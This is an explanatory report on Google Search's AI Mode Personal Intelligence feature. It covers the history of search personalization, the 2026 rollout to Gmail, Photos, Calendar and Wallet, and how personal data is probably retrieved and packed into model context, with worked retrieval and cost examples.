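# Personal Intelligence in Google Search's AI Mode

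## How did Google Search use personal data before January 2026?

Personal Intelligence is Google's name for features that let its AI use a person's Google data, such as emails and photographs, to shape its answers. In *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, Google announced on January 22, 2026 that paying subscribers could connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in conversation. By then, Google had been personalizing Search for more than twenty years. For most of that time, it used personal data to move some links up the results page and others down. It had also tried several times before 2026 to include users' private email and photographs in the results.

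### Links, summaries and conversation

An ordinary Google search returns a ranked list of links, and the reader opens a few to find the answer. AI Overviews put a short summary above that list, with links to supporting pages. A customized version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, writes the summary. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, announced the US release on May 14, 2024, and set out the plans in *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024). Google hoped to reach more than a billion people by the end of that year (SiliconANGLE, 2024). By March 2025, it counted more than a billion AI Overviews users.

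Many searches produce no AI Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), one appears only when Google's systems predict that a summary will add something to the usual results and have high confidence in its quality. Google tries not to show the summaries for highly sensitive topics and may not show them for breaking news.

AI Mode answers a question with a written reply that contains links, and this reply is the main thing on the page. The user can ask follow-up questions without restating the subject. For example, someone who has asked for a comparison of cats and dogs can then ask "Which one lives longer?" and get an answer about cats and dogs. AI Mode writes answers to far more queries than AI Overviews do, but like AI Overviews, it shows a plain list of links when confidence is low. The two products use different models and techniques, so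 the same question will often bring up different links in each.

Google started AI Mode on March 5, 2025 as an opt-in test for subscribers, opened it to everyone in the US on May 20, and added more than 180 countries and territories in August. Google reported in *Introducing AI Mode in the UK* that early users' questions were two or three times as long as traditional queries. In its sample question, a user asks for things to do in Edinburgh with friends and adds that the friends love food and music and want to get off the beaten track. Much of the extra length in this example is personal context that the user typed by hand.

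AI Mode answers such questions using a method Google calls query fan-out. The model breaks the question into subtopics, runs many searches at the same time, and combines the results into one reply. The searches cover the web and Google's own data, including its shopping data and the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* gives the example of a question about how sleep tracking differs between a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat. The model plans its searches and changes the plan based on what it finds. It might run one search for each device, then another on a point where the first results disagree. According to Reid's *AI in Search* (2025), a more thorough version called Deep Search can run hundreds of searches for a single report.

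### Twenty years of reordered links

Google uses the word "personalization" more narrowly than most people would. In *Some thoughts on personalization* (2011), the Google engineer Amit Singhal distinguished it from "context", which included the language of a query, the searcher's location and the query typed just before. For example, everyone in Columbus who searches for pizza sees restaurants in Columbus. Singhal used "personalization" for results based on facts about the individual searcher, such as past queries, clicks and social contacts. The distinction still matters in practice because Search keeps using a person's general area, language and device type after they turn personalization off, according to Google's help page.

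Google began ordering results by a user's past searches on June 28, 2005, when it announced an experiment called Personalized Search (Google, 2005). Users signed up with a Google Account. Someone who often looked up music and then typed "bass" might see pages about the instrument ahead of pages about the fish. On February 2, 2007, Google made the feature standard for anyone signed in. In *Personally speaking*, Kamvar and Mayer (2007) used a similar example, in which a football fan and a marine biologist both search for "dolphins". They warned that the effect was subtle and that users might see no difference at first. Users could avoid personalized results by signing out.

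On December 4, 2009, Google began personalizing results for signed-out visitors too, using a cookie (a small file stored in the browser) to track their searches, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google Enables Personalizes Search for Signed-Out Users* (2009). Visitors could still opt out, but only if they knew about the personalization. By 2011, the cookie gave Google access to up to 180 days of past searches.

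Singhal said the system looked at a person's history for patterns (the sites the person usually visited for a given topic) and preferences (the topics the person tended to care about). For example, an apple farmer who read about apple varieties became more likely to see results about the fruit than about the computer company. The company's pages still appeared, but lower in the list.

He wrote that Google was not confident enough in its inferences to decide that a reader wanted the *New York Times* and not the *Wall Street Journal*. He listed nine possible meanings of the query "smx", among them an airport, a camcorder and a submarine, and gave this kind of ambiguity as a reason for returning a varied list instead of a single result. The list seems to be the most important thing to know about the older kind of personalization, because a user whom Google has misjudged can scroll down to the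 right link. A written answer based on the same bad guess has no alternatives below it, although the user can ask again.

Google's aim in using personal data has changed little. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical paper on the new feature, illustrates it with a search for "running shoes". People searching for these usually want brands and styles they like rather than a generic list of bestsellers. Ranking can only partly help. It can move a favorite brand's page from sixth place to second, but the searcher still has to visit the page and choose the shoes.

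In the 2020s Google used personal data for slightly more than reordering results. Google (2022) described film and television suggestions for people who search "what to watch", based partly on the streaming services they have selected, and recipe suggestions for people who search "dinner ideas". Google also began telling users whether a result was personalized, in a panel called "About this result".

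Most personalization in Search remained modest, at least as Google describes it. According to a March 2026 copy of Google's help page, personalization affects only some results. It can change the order of individual links or whole blocks, for instance by putting videos above web pages for someone whose history shows a preference for video. A "Try without" link at the bottom of the results page shows the same search without personalization, and Google acknowledges that the two versions sometimes look identical. This fits what Kamvar and Mayer wrote nineteen years earlier, but it is Google's account of its own system, not an independent measurement of how much results differ between people.

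### Looking things up in Gmail and Photos

Before January 2026, Google Search mostly did not use people's emails and photographs. Venkatachary writes that using one's personal information has historically meant going from product to product, such as opening Gmail to find a flight reservation or scrolling through Google Photos to find a memory. This is a fair description of most people's habits, but it leaves out at least three earlier attempts to use such information in Search itself.

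The most ambitious of these efforts, *Search, plus Your World* (2012), began on January 10, 2012. It added private material to the results of signed-in users who searched in English. The material included posts and photos from Google+ and photos from Picasa, which were then Google's social network and photo service. When Singhal, who wrote the announcement, searched for "Chikoo", the name of both his dog and a fruit, the results included pictures of both. The system found private photos through their captions, comments and album titles. Google labeled each personal result to show who could see it and added a switch to hide them all.

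Gmail followed on August 14, 2013. In *Just ask Google for your flights, reservations, package delivery info and more*, Livne (2013) announced that English-speaking users in the US could type or say "Is my flight on time?" and get an answer from their email. They could also ask for their hotel's address, the status of an order, their plans for the next day, or their photos from a place such as Thailand. Google Now, an earlier phone assistant, had offered much of this for more than a year. In May 2017, Engadget (2017) reported a "Personal" tab under Search's "More" menu that showed only the user's own items, such as Gmail messages and calendar events.

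Search could read a flight confirmation more than twelve years before Personal Intelligence, but it used the information differently. In every example in Livne's announcement, the user asks for a stored item, such as hotel details, or for a summary of several items. A user who wanted to know where to have dinner near the hotel would have needed to look up the hotel first, then include its neighborhood in a second search.

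Google's chatbot went through a similar stage, starting on September 19, 2023, when the company connected Bard, later renamed Gemini, to other Google services. *Google is adding Bard to Gmail, Maps and YouTube* (Liedtke, 2023) presented the move as part of Google's competition with OpenAI and Microsoft. In its own post, Google said Bard could find and show information from Gmail, Docs, Drive and several other products, even when the answer was spread across more than one of them. In the Gemini app, users could later type "@Gmail" in a request to have the model look there for their flight details, but they still had to know where the information was and direct the model to it.

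In May 2025, Reid wrote that users would soon be able to connect Gmail to AI Mode, but the connection did not arrive until January 2026. Her example was a question about a weekend in Nashville with friends who love food and music. With Gmail connected, AI Mode could suggest restaurants with outdoor seating based on the person's earlier bookings, and events near the hotel named in a confirmation email. *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally* (Stein, 2025) announced a narrower feature. From August 21, 2025, AI Mode tailored answers about restaurants and cafes for people in the US who had joined the Labs experiment, using their earlier AI Mode conversations and the places they had searched for or tapped on in Search and Maps. A request for a quick lunch might bring up Italian or plant-based places with outdoor tables if the person's past activity suggested those preferences.

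### The Gemini app goes first

Google released Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app on January 14, 2026, eight days before it reached Search. The beta was available to US subscribers to the paid AI Pro and AI Ultra plans, and only on personal accounts. They could connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search with one tap, which let the model use their emails, photos, and viewing and search histories. Google left the connections off by default and let users choose which apps to include.

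In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Josh Woodward (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, explains the feature with a story about buying tires. He was in line at the shop and didn't know the tire size for his 2019 Honda minivan. He points out that any chatbot could have found the size, but Gemini also suggested one set of tires for daily driving and another for all weather conditions, citing family road trips to Oklahoma that it found in Google Photos. When he reached the counter, Gemini read his license plate number from a photo. It also searched Gmail to help identify the van's exact trim.

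Woodward's anecdote shows what Google was trying to add, though it is poor evidence of how well the product works. Finding the plate number is a lookup, like a more advanced version of "Is my flight on time?". The all-weather tire suggestion went further, because Woodward asked only about tires and the model used old holiday photos without being asked to. Fortune made the same distinction in its report on the launch, noting that Gemini could already retrieve information from these apps and could now reason across it. Google's terms for existing users also distinguish the two. People who had linked their apps before January kept those links, with limited features such as basic retrieval, until they chose to switch to the new version.

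The Gemini app and AI Mode are easy to confuse because they run on the same family of models. The app is a chatbot that Google is turning into a general assistant. Woodward writes that it uses connected data to answer requests and "to do things for you". AI Mode is part of Search. It works with Google's long-standing systems for ranking pages and filtering spam, is meant to support its statements with material from the web, and presents links.

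Both products face the same limit on how much input they can process. A language model takes in its input as tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of one. Pictures and video are also broken into tokens, as *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) explains. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can consider at once, and it has to hold the question, the earlier conversation and any retrieved emails. Gemini 3, the model series behind Personal Intelligence at its launch, has a window of one million tokens. Venkatachary writes that one person's emails and photos often exceed that "by orders of magnitude", which taken literally means a hundred times or more. Google therefore cannot give the model a whole inbox and has to select a small part of the material for each question.

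## What did Google launch on January 22, 2026, and who can use it now?

On January 22, 2026, Google began letting AI Mode read users' Gmail and Google Photos. The feature was available to people in the US who searched in English and paid for Google's AI Pro or AI Ultra plan. Google released it through Labs, its program for experimental features, and left both connections off until the user turned them on. Only personal Google accounts qualified, so people couldn't use the feature with company or school accounts on Workspace, Google's set of office apps.

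Google has since dropped the subscription requirement, opened the feature to much of the world, and added Calendar and Wallet. It is less clear whether people in Paris or London can connect any apps.

### Sneakers, ice cream and a coat for Chicago

Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, wrote the January announcement and included an example from his own shopping. When he was looking for sneakers, AI Mode suggested a new style from a brand he had just bought from, and he bought the pair immediately. Stein doesn't say where AI Mode got its information about the earlier purchase, but it was probably a receipt in Gmail.

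In his next example, a family wants things to do and places to eat on an upcoming trip. AI Mode gets their destination from the hotel booking in Gmail and infers some idea of what they enjoy from Google Photos. It might suggest an interactive museum for the children and an old-fashioned ice cream parlor, the latter because the photo library contains a lot of ice cream selfies.

The coat example relies mostly on email. Someone needs a coat for a trip but doesn't type the destination or month. AI Mode finds the flight confirmation in Gmail, which shows that the trip is to Chicago in March. It also uses information about which brands the person likes and where they shop, then suggests windproof coats in a style that suits them.

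Stein also suggests some questions just for fun, such as what the title and genre would be if the user's life were a movie. AI Mode has to answer that almost entirely from the user's own data, because no web page has the answer.

Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) added more examples in March. A user looking for a bag to go with new shoes gets suggestions that include purses with gold hardware, because the shoes are gold. Another user describes a fault in a device without remembering the model, and Google's AI finds the model in a purchase receipt and gives the right reset steps. A traveler with a layover gets meal ideas that allow for the walk between gates and the time left before boarding. Gates often change after the airline sends its confirmation, so the layover example presumably needs current flight data as well as email.

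Google offered the March examples for AI Mode, the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome together, so they may not all work equally well in Search. Google presents only one of all these examples, Stein's sneakers, as something that actually happened.

### Turning it on

At launch, Google expected subscribers to see an invitation in AI Mode within a few days. Those who didn't could tap their profile picture in Search, choose "Search personalization" and then "Connected Content Apps", and connect "Workspace" and Google Photos. "Workspace" here meant Gmail. The label is confusing because, as Search Engine Journal pointed out, people with work or school Workspace accounts can't use the feature. Google seems to have chosen it because it planned to add more apps. On an April copy of its setup page, Google describes Gmail as the first of several Workspace apps, with Calendar and Drive to follow.

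According to the same page, users must be at least 18 and have two other settings turned on: Web & App Activity, which saves their searches and other activity to their Google Account, and Search personalization, which lets Google use that record to tailor results. Someone who had turned either off for privacy reasons would have to turn it back on before AI Mode could use their email, so they can't share their inbox with AI Mode while withholding their search history.

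Gmail has a separate setting called "Smart features in other Google products". To turn it on from a computer, the user opens Gmail's settings, chooses "See all settings", and goes to "Google Workspace smart features" under the "General" tab. Google recommends this setting to people who want "more personalized" responses but doesn't list it as a requirement, and leaves unclear how much AI Mode can do with Gmail when it is off. The user must also complete settings in Google Photos before Search can use their Google Photos library.

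When someone connects an app to AI Mode, the permission covers all of what Google calls its Search services, which include Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. Someone who only wants help with one document or picture can upload it to AI Mode without connecting an app.

In Search, two new settings are replacing Web & App Activity and Search personalization, according to Google's help page *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, which was online in June. Search Services History controls whether Google saves a person's activity, and Personalized Recommendations controls whether Google tailors results to them. Google carried over people's earlier choices. If both old settings were on, both new ones are on. People who had let Google save their activity but had refused tailored results start with the new history setting on and the other one off,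 so they have to turn on Personalized Recommendations before connecting Gmail.

Google planned to make this change gradually over several months, so two people following the same instructions could see different menus. *AI Mode Personal Intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reports that by November 23, Google's help page required users to be 18 or older and to have both history and personalized recommendations turned on. The article is labeled "AI-assisted," but these requirements are consistent with Google's own pages from the summer.

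Chen also quotes a line from the help page that broadens the meaning of "Personal Intelligence". In January, Google used the name in Search for answers based on connected apps. By November, it also covered answers in which AI Mode "references previous searches and activity", and connecting apps was a further step. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* gives the example of explaining physics in terms of tennis to someone who often searches for tennis. Google can also use profile details (such as age, gender and home address), saved places, and data from outside services the person has linked. So AI Mode may already be tailoring its answers for someone who has never connected an app, even though Gmail, Photos and Wallet stay disconnected until the user connects them.

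### From US subscribers to most of the world

Google made the feature free in the US on March 17, 54 days after the launch. Its announcement was slightly ambiguous because "free-tier users" came at the end of a sentence about AI Mode, the Gemini app and Chrome, and could be read as applying only to the last two. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Working" On Expanding AI Mode Personal Intelligence Globally* (2026) reported that AI Mode's version was open to everyone in the US who opted in. Someone asked Google's Nick Fox whether the company had forgotten its paying subscribers in other countries, and he replied, "working on it, stay tuned."

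Those subscribers waited until May 6, when Stein announced a worldwide release for the AI Pro and AI Ultra plans, according to *AI Mode “Personal Intelligence” Goes Global* (2026), from the Japanese technology site Jetstream. The feature reached Japan about two days later. Jetstream's *Google AI Mode “Personal Intelligence” Now Available in Japan* (2026) reported that users could connect only Gmail and Photos, with Calendar and Drive marked "Coming Soon". It also found that the window for choosing apps appeared the first time but couldn't be reopened. Google had promised that people could turn connections on or off at any time, but these early users in Japan apparently couldn't, at least from within AI Mode.

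On May 19, at its I/O conference, Google removed the subscription requirement abroad as well. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) describes an expansion to "nearly 200 countries and territories across 98 languages". Google also announced that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users, a figure that covers everyone who uses AI Mode, whether or not they have connected an app.

Google promised at I/O that Calendar would come "soon". On November 23, Google listed it among the apps people could already connect.

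| Date in 2026 | Apps | Who could connect them |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | Gmail, Photos | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the US, in English |
| March 17 | Gmail, Photos | Anyone eligible in the US, without a subscription |
| May 6 | Gmail, Photos | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers worldwide |
| May 19 | Gmail, Photos; Calendar promised | People in nearly 200 countries and territories, without a subscription |
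| November 23 | Gmail, Photos, Calendar, Wallet; Drive and the Gemini app promised | Google announced no separate country list for Wallet |

All the rows apply to adults with personal accounts.

### What AI Mode can do with Wallet

Google Wallet stores payment cards, tickets and passes. The Gemini app gained a Wallet connection on November 13, and ten days later Stein (2026) announced one for AI Mode in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) gives the fullest account of that post. With Wallet connected, AI Mode can help people plan toward financial goals, find everyday spending to cut, and get more from their cards' cash-back categories, travel perks and reward points.

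To recommend a card for groceries, for example, AI Mode could check Wallet for the cards the person has and look up on the web what each one pays back on groceries. All the examples Newsroom America reports are about money, so they don't show whether AI Mode can also read the tickets and boarding passes that many people keep in Wallet.

The connection is read-only. Google says AI Mode "can't move, manage, or invest your money", and *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (Schenck, 2026) likewise describes access to information about spending but not to the money itself. This should reassure people who worry about an AI system making payments by mistake. It doesn't protect someone who follows bad advice about which card to use. The information is also still sensitive, because a year of card spending can reveal a great deal about a person's health, habits and relationships.

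The promise also applies only to this connection. AI Mode has separate connections for carrying out tasks. According to MacRumors' *Google Search Now Connects to Instacart, Canva and YouTube Music* (2026), people in the US who search in English have been able to link these services since July. They can add a recipe's ingredients to an Instacart cart, get flyer templates from Canva, or save a playlist to YouTube Music. MacRumors calls these "connected apps" too, but Gmail and Wallet are connected to give AI Mode background for its answers. At I/O, Google also announced the Universal Cart, a shopping cart built on Wallet that lets people check out with Google Pay. People can therefore buy things through Google Search, but not through the Personal Intelligence connection to Wallet.

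Two other changes in the November announcement don't require connecting an app. AI Overviews and AI Mode began using more of a person's recent searches, so someone planning a trip can start a new conversation and pick up where they left off. Even people who have never opened AI Mode will see AI Overviews tailored to their recent searches. Google also said it would soon add a "Personalization" icon that shows what personal context went into an answer.

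### Apps and countries in December 2026

Four apps are available as of early December: Gmail, Photos, Calendar and Wallet. Wallet began rolling out on November 23, so some people may not have it yet. Google said Drive and the Gemini app would follow "in the coming weeks", but neither appears to have arrived.

Connecting Drive would let AI Mode use documents, spreadsheets and PDFs. Google's example is a personal plan for preparing a tax return, based on papers in several files. Connecting Gemini would let a person start an idea in the Gemini app and continue it in AI Mode, or the other way round. Schenck writes that AI Mode could already access users' Gemini history, which is hard to reconcile with Google's presentation of the link as new. The new connection may share more than the old one did.

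It is less clear which countries have the feature. Google lists the places where AI Mode works, but Personal Intelligence may not be available in all of them. Coverage in Europe is doubtful because Google left out the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) when it expanded the Gemini app's version around the world, according to PhoneArena's *Google is expanding one of the best Gemini features across the world*.

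Google's figure of "nearly 200 countries and territories" doesn't show whether Personal Intelligence in AI Mode is available in Europe. The standard international list of country codes has 249 entries, and the Gemini app's release leaves out 32 places, so Google could exclude all 32 from AI Mode and still have more than 200 left. The exclusion from the Gemini app makes a similar exclusion from AI Mode plausible, but Google has released the two versions on different schedules and may have made different decisions about Europe. For now, the surest way for someone in London or Paris to check is to look for the list of connected apps in their Search settings.

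Availability can also differ by app. On its April setup page, Google warns that connecting Photos "isn't available in all regions", but doesn't name them. The warning is odd because the page otherwise limits the whole feature to the US. Google may have written it ahead of the international release, or may have excluded some places within the US.

That help center page also contradicted Google's March announcement. On April 15, four weeks after the free US release, it still listed an AI Pro or AI Ultra subscription and access to the AI Mode experiment in Labs as requirements. The page was probably out of date, since Search Engine Roundtable's report matches the announcement.

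## How does AI Mode turn emails and photos into an answer?

To answer a personal question, AI Mode searches the connected apps for relevant items, condenses what it finds, and gives the result to a Gemini model along with material from the web. The model writes the answer using a small selection of the person's emails and photos. If the selection is wrong, the answer probably will be too, even if the model is very good.

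Most of what Google has published about this process is in *Building Personal Intelligence*, a January 2026 paper by Venkatachary. It has a diagram and one long example, but no formulas or measurements. Researchers outside Google have described similar systems in more detail, and their work gives some idea of how the undocumented parts might work.

### The model, the engine and the apps

Google built new software, the Personal Intelligence engine, that sits between the Gemini model and the apps a user has connected. The model sends the engine a request, and the engine retrieves matching items from those apps for the model to read.

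Such a request is a tool call, an instruction the model writes for another program instead of text for the user. The instruction might be to search Gmail for hotel confirmations with arrival dates after today. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model can then make another call based on them. Venkatachary writes that the model runs these searches "agentically", which seems to mean that it chooses the searches itself and can run several for one question.

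Finding a booking number may need only one successful tool call, but suggesting where to eat on a trip is harder because the model has to relate a hotel's address to a flight time and to years of restaurant bookings. Venkatachary says the system's two main strengths are retrieving details and reasoning across many sources, and that it often combines them.

The paper is mainly about the Gemini app. Its diagram shows Search as a second product on the same engine, marked "coming soon". Google's help page on connecting apps to Search is the best confirmation that AI Mode works similarly. According to an April copy of the page, if someone asks for restaurants for an upcoming trip, Google's models might look in the person's emails and photos for the hotel reservation, the flight itinerary and restaurants from earlier trips. AI Mode would then summarize that information and recommend places near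 the hotel.

The help page doesn't mention the engine, context packing or dense retrieval. AI Mode very likely uses all three, since the diagram shows Search using the same engine, but Google may have changed some parts for Search. The two products also started with different data. Venkatachary's example includes past Gemini chats and YouTube history, while AI Mode began with Gmail, Google Photos and the person's search activity.

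### Deciding whether to look

The system first has to separate personal questions from general ones. Venkatachary writes that it does this partly so that it can answer general questions faster. Google's *Personal Intelligence* page says the Gemini app similarly checks whether a person's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. Neither source explains how the check works. One simple method would be to leave the decision to the model, which can answer without calling the engine.

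It is easy to tell that "What time is my flight?" needs personal data and that "What is the capital of Peru?" doesn't. "Is a rail pass worth it?" is harder to classify because the answer could depend on a trip the person has booked but hasn't mentioned. If the system treats this as a general question, the answer may be accurate but no more useful than an ordinary guide. Using personal data for a question that doesn't need it makes people wait longer and can bring an irrelevant personal detail into the answer.

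### Finding emails by meaning

Venkatachary writes that the engine's retrieval builds on Google's research on dense retrieval, including its Gemini Embeddings. Dense retrieval uses an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the system can find relevant items by comparing vectors. A system usually computes the vectors for stored emails in advance, so it only has to compute the query's vector when the user asks a question.

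The most common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

Here q is the query's vector and e is the email's. The dot product q · e is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. Each vector's length, |q| or |e|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the vectors' directions. A score of 1 means that they point the same way, and a score of 0 means that they are at right angles, which usually indicates unrelated texts.

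As a toy example, suppose each vector has just three numbers, for travel, food and work. The query "places to eat near my hotel" gets the vector (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. The three emails below also have vectors of length 5, so each score is q · e divided by 25.

| Email subject | Vector | q · e | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your Denver stay, June 12–14 | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 0.96 |
| Table for two, Friday at 7:30 | (0, 5, 0) | 20 | 0.80 |
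| Budget meeting over lunch | (0, 3, 4) | 12 | 0.48 |

A search for the words "hotel" or "eat" would match none of these subject lines. Dense retrieval puts the hotel booking first and the restaurant booking second, and a system that kept the top two would drop the budget meeting. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single position rarely has a meaning as simple as "food". Google hasn't published the engine's scoring formula, so this example assumes cosine similarity, which is common practice.

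This kind of score measures only how close two texts are in meaning, so a confirmation for last year's stay in Denver would also score about 0.96. To find the right booking, the engine has to use the dates, so it probably combines dense retrieval with ordinary filters, such as date and sender. Dense retrieval can also struggle with exact strings such as a booking code, where matching characters works better.

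Hybrid retrieval combines dense retrieval with word matching. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026) evaluates it on one person's history in LINE, a messaging app, and compares ways of representing messages for search. How messages are represented matters a lot for personal data, because a message such as "Yes, 8 works" is almost useless without the messages before it. Many email replies have the same problem.

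Another option is to organize the data before searching it. *Personalizing Large Language Models using Retrieval Augmented Generation and Knowledge Graph* (2025) turns a calendar into a graph of linked facts, then makes vectors from the graph instead of the raw entries. A dinner would become a set of links between a person, a restaurant and a date. ChatGPT generated the calendar entries for a fictional man named Alex. We can't tell from either study which method Google chose, and their data, one person's chats and an invented calendar, are very different from a billion users' inboxes.

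Photos need an extra step because most have no text to search. *TAMEing Long Contexts in Personalization* (2025) describes an assistant that picks out the people and objects in a user's picture, then uses separate embedding models for images and text to find related memories. Google could do something similar, or it could search descriptions it has already made from the photos. Venkatachary writes only that the system works across text, photos and video.

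### Fitting an inbox into the model

The selection has to be small because many people's data won't fit in the context window. Suppose someone has 50,000 emails with an average of 300 tokens each. These are illustrative figures, not Google's:

50,000 emails × 300 tokens = 15,000,000 tokens

That is 15 times a window of one million tokens, before counting photos. The collection would have to be larger for emails and photos to exceed the window "by orders of magnitude", as Venkatachary claims they often do. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per picture, the same person would need about 85,000 pictures to reach 100 times the window. Few people have that many, but long videos can add tokens quickly.

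Cost is another reason to select. Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*, gives a developer price of $3 per million input tokens for one of Google's newest models. At that price:

- The whole inbox would cost $45 per question, if the model could take it in 15 batches.
- One full context window would cost $3.
- Twenty complete emails would come to 6,000 tokens and cost 1.8 cents.
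- Twenty summaries of 50 tokens each would come to 1,000 tokens and cost 0.3 cents.

For a million questions, the full windows would cost $3 million and the 20 complete emails would cost $18,000. Google presumably pays less than it charges developers. The calculation also leaves out the web results, the searches and the text the model writes. The gap is still so large that Google would have a strong reason to select a few emails even if the whole inbox fit.

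Google calls its solution context packing, which Venkatachary describes as a technique to "dynamically identify and synthesize appropriate pieces of information" for the model's working memory. "Identify" presumably means choosing items, and "synthesize" combining or shortening them. Google's help page supports this reading, since it lists summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails and photos as material AI Mode may use to answer a question. If an email is short or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the whole email.

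Packing resembles a standard design called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey of the field, divides RAG into retrieving material, extracting and summarizing the parts relevant to the question, and generating an answer. The assistant in *TAMEing Long Contexts in Personalization* follows the same order but also filters out noise after retrieval. Google has not said how many items its engine keeps, how it shortens them, or whether the same Gemini model shortens them and writes the answer.

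Choosing a few items works well when they contain the answer, but a few items wouldn't be enough for some of Google's examples. In the ice cream parlor example from Google's January announcement, one selfie would be weak evidence that a family loves ice cream. To learn that there are many such selfies, the system would have to retrieve a lot of photos or use a summary it made earlier. The question about what to title a film of the user's life is harder still, because it gives dense retrieval almost nothing to match. Both examples suggest that the system has some kind of general summary of the user, but Google's paper doesn't confirm this.

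### Combining personal data with the web

The paper explains even less about how the engine's results are combined with web results, which matter more in AI Mode than in the Gemini app. At the feature's launch, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that query fan-out would be able to draw on Gmail and Google Photos as well as the public web. If so, AI Mode runs some of its searches on the user's inbox.

AI Mode could include a personal detail in its web search, or it could search without the detail and use it afterward to choose among the results. In Google's example of a coat for Chicago in March, searching for windproof coats makes sense because a general search for coats might return too few suitable ones. AI Mode could consider a favorite brand later, when it compares the coats it has found.

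A wrong detail can do more harm if AI Mode uses it to search than if it uses it afterward to choose among the results. If AI Mode searches only for a brand that the person no longer likes, the results won't include better coats from other brands. The model would still have those alternatives if AI Mode applied the brand preference after searching. Google hasn't documented which details AI Mode uses at which stage, and it may well use them at both.

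### One question from start to finish

Suppose someone in the US asks AI Mode to list restaurants near their hotel for an upcoming trip. Venkatachary uses this question as an example for the Gemini app, and Google's help page has almost the same one for AI Mode. Both mention the hotel reservation, the flight and past restaurants. The details and the web search in the table are invented to show how the process could work.

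| Search | What it returns | What reaches the model | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings in Gmail | Confirmations for Denver in June and for Boston last October | The Denver hotel's address, June 12–14 | Recommend restaurants in Boston |
| Flights in Gmail | An itinerary and a later email about a two-hour delay | Landing at 9:40 p.m. on Friday | Suggest dinner while the person is still on the plane |
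| Restaurant bookings in Gmail | 14 confirmations from three years | "Often books Thai and Vietnamese places, usually for two" | Follow the tastes of a client who chose the restaurants |
| Meals in Google Photos | 30 pictures from earlier trips | "Often eats outdoors" | Favor patios because people take more photos in good light |
| Restaurants on the web and in Google's data | Menus, reviews and opening hours | A dozen places with distances and hours | Recommend a restaurant that has closed |

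The web search has to wait for the hotel search because AI Mode needs an address to look for nearby restaurants. The other searches don't depend on one another. Together they return 18 emails, or about 5,400 tokens at 300 each, which packing might reduce to a 100-token note. The 30 pictures would add 30,000 tokens at the assumed rate, so replacing them with a short description would save far more tokens than shortening the emails.

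The model then compares the dozen restaurants with the note. For Friday, it might pick a place near the hotel that serves food until midnight, and for Saturday, a Vietnamese restaurant with a patio. Ideally, it would explain that it chose the Friday restaurant because of the late flight, so the person could notice if the time was wrong.

If the system wrongly treated the question as a general one before running these searches, they could be pointless. AI Mode would not have the hotel's details, so it would have to ask for the address or return popular restaurants near the person's current location.

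The hotel search can also fail when the software works perfectly. If a friend booked the room, the confirmation is probably in the friend's inbox. AI Mode might still find the flight to Denver and recommend restaurants downtown, even though the hotel is near the airport. Asking where the person is staying would be better, but the system would first have to detect that the address is missing.

Packing can introduce an error even when the search succeeds. The engine may find both flight emails, but if the summary includes the original landing time and omits the delay, the model can't account for it. The model can also make mistakes when writing the answer, such as attributing one restaurant's opening hours to another.

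Some of these mistakes are easier to spot than others. Anyone going to Denver will notice a list of restaurants in Boston. But a list based on a client's favorite food looks reasonable, so the user may never find out why it includes so many steakhouses. I would worry more about this second kind of mistake for choices more expensive than dinner.

The chance of some error also grows with the number of steps. If five steps each worked 95% of the time, and their failures were independent, all five would work about 77% of the time. Google hasn't published the real rates, and some failures would barely affect the answer. In this example, if the photos were missed, the person might not get a patio.

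Users benefit from seeing which details went into an answer. Google says on its Gemini app page that Gemini will try to name or explain the information it used, and that users can ask if it doesn't. For AI Mode, Google has promised the "Personalization" icon. Newsroom America reports that people will also be able to reply with a correction such as "I'm no longer a vegetarian." In the Denver example, typing the hotel's name would immediately fix a failed hotel search.

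### Speed, depth and the current model

More searching can improve an answer, but it takes time. Suppose each search in the Denver example took half a second. Running all five in sequence would take 2.5 seconds, while running the four app searches together and then the web search would take one second. Venkatachary writes that Google built the engine partly to retrieve data from several sources at once. The model also needs time to process the results and determine whether to search again.

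In the Gemini app, people may see the word "Personalizing" while they wait. Those using the slower "Thinking" or "Pro" models can choose "Answer now" to get a faster response. Venkatachary doesn't say whether AI Mode would have the same button.

The choice of model involves a similar tradeoff. *Google Search with Gemini 3* (Reid, 2025) describes sending the hardest questions to Google's most capable model and simpler ones to faster models. According to Search Engine Journal, Google uses its Flash models in AI Mode because they cost less and respond faster, which matters at the scale of Search.

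When Google added Personal Intelligence to AI Mode in January, the default model was Gemini 3 Flash, which had arrived there in December 2025. But Google's help page listed the slower, stronger Gemini 3 Pro for the new feature, so early subscribers apparently got Pro for personal questions. When Google announced free access in March, it didn't say which model nonsubscribers would get.

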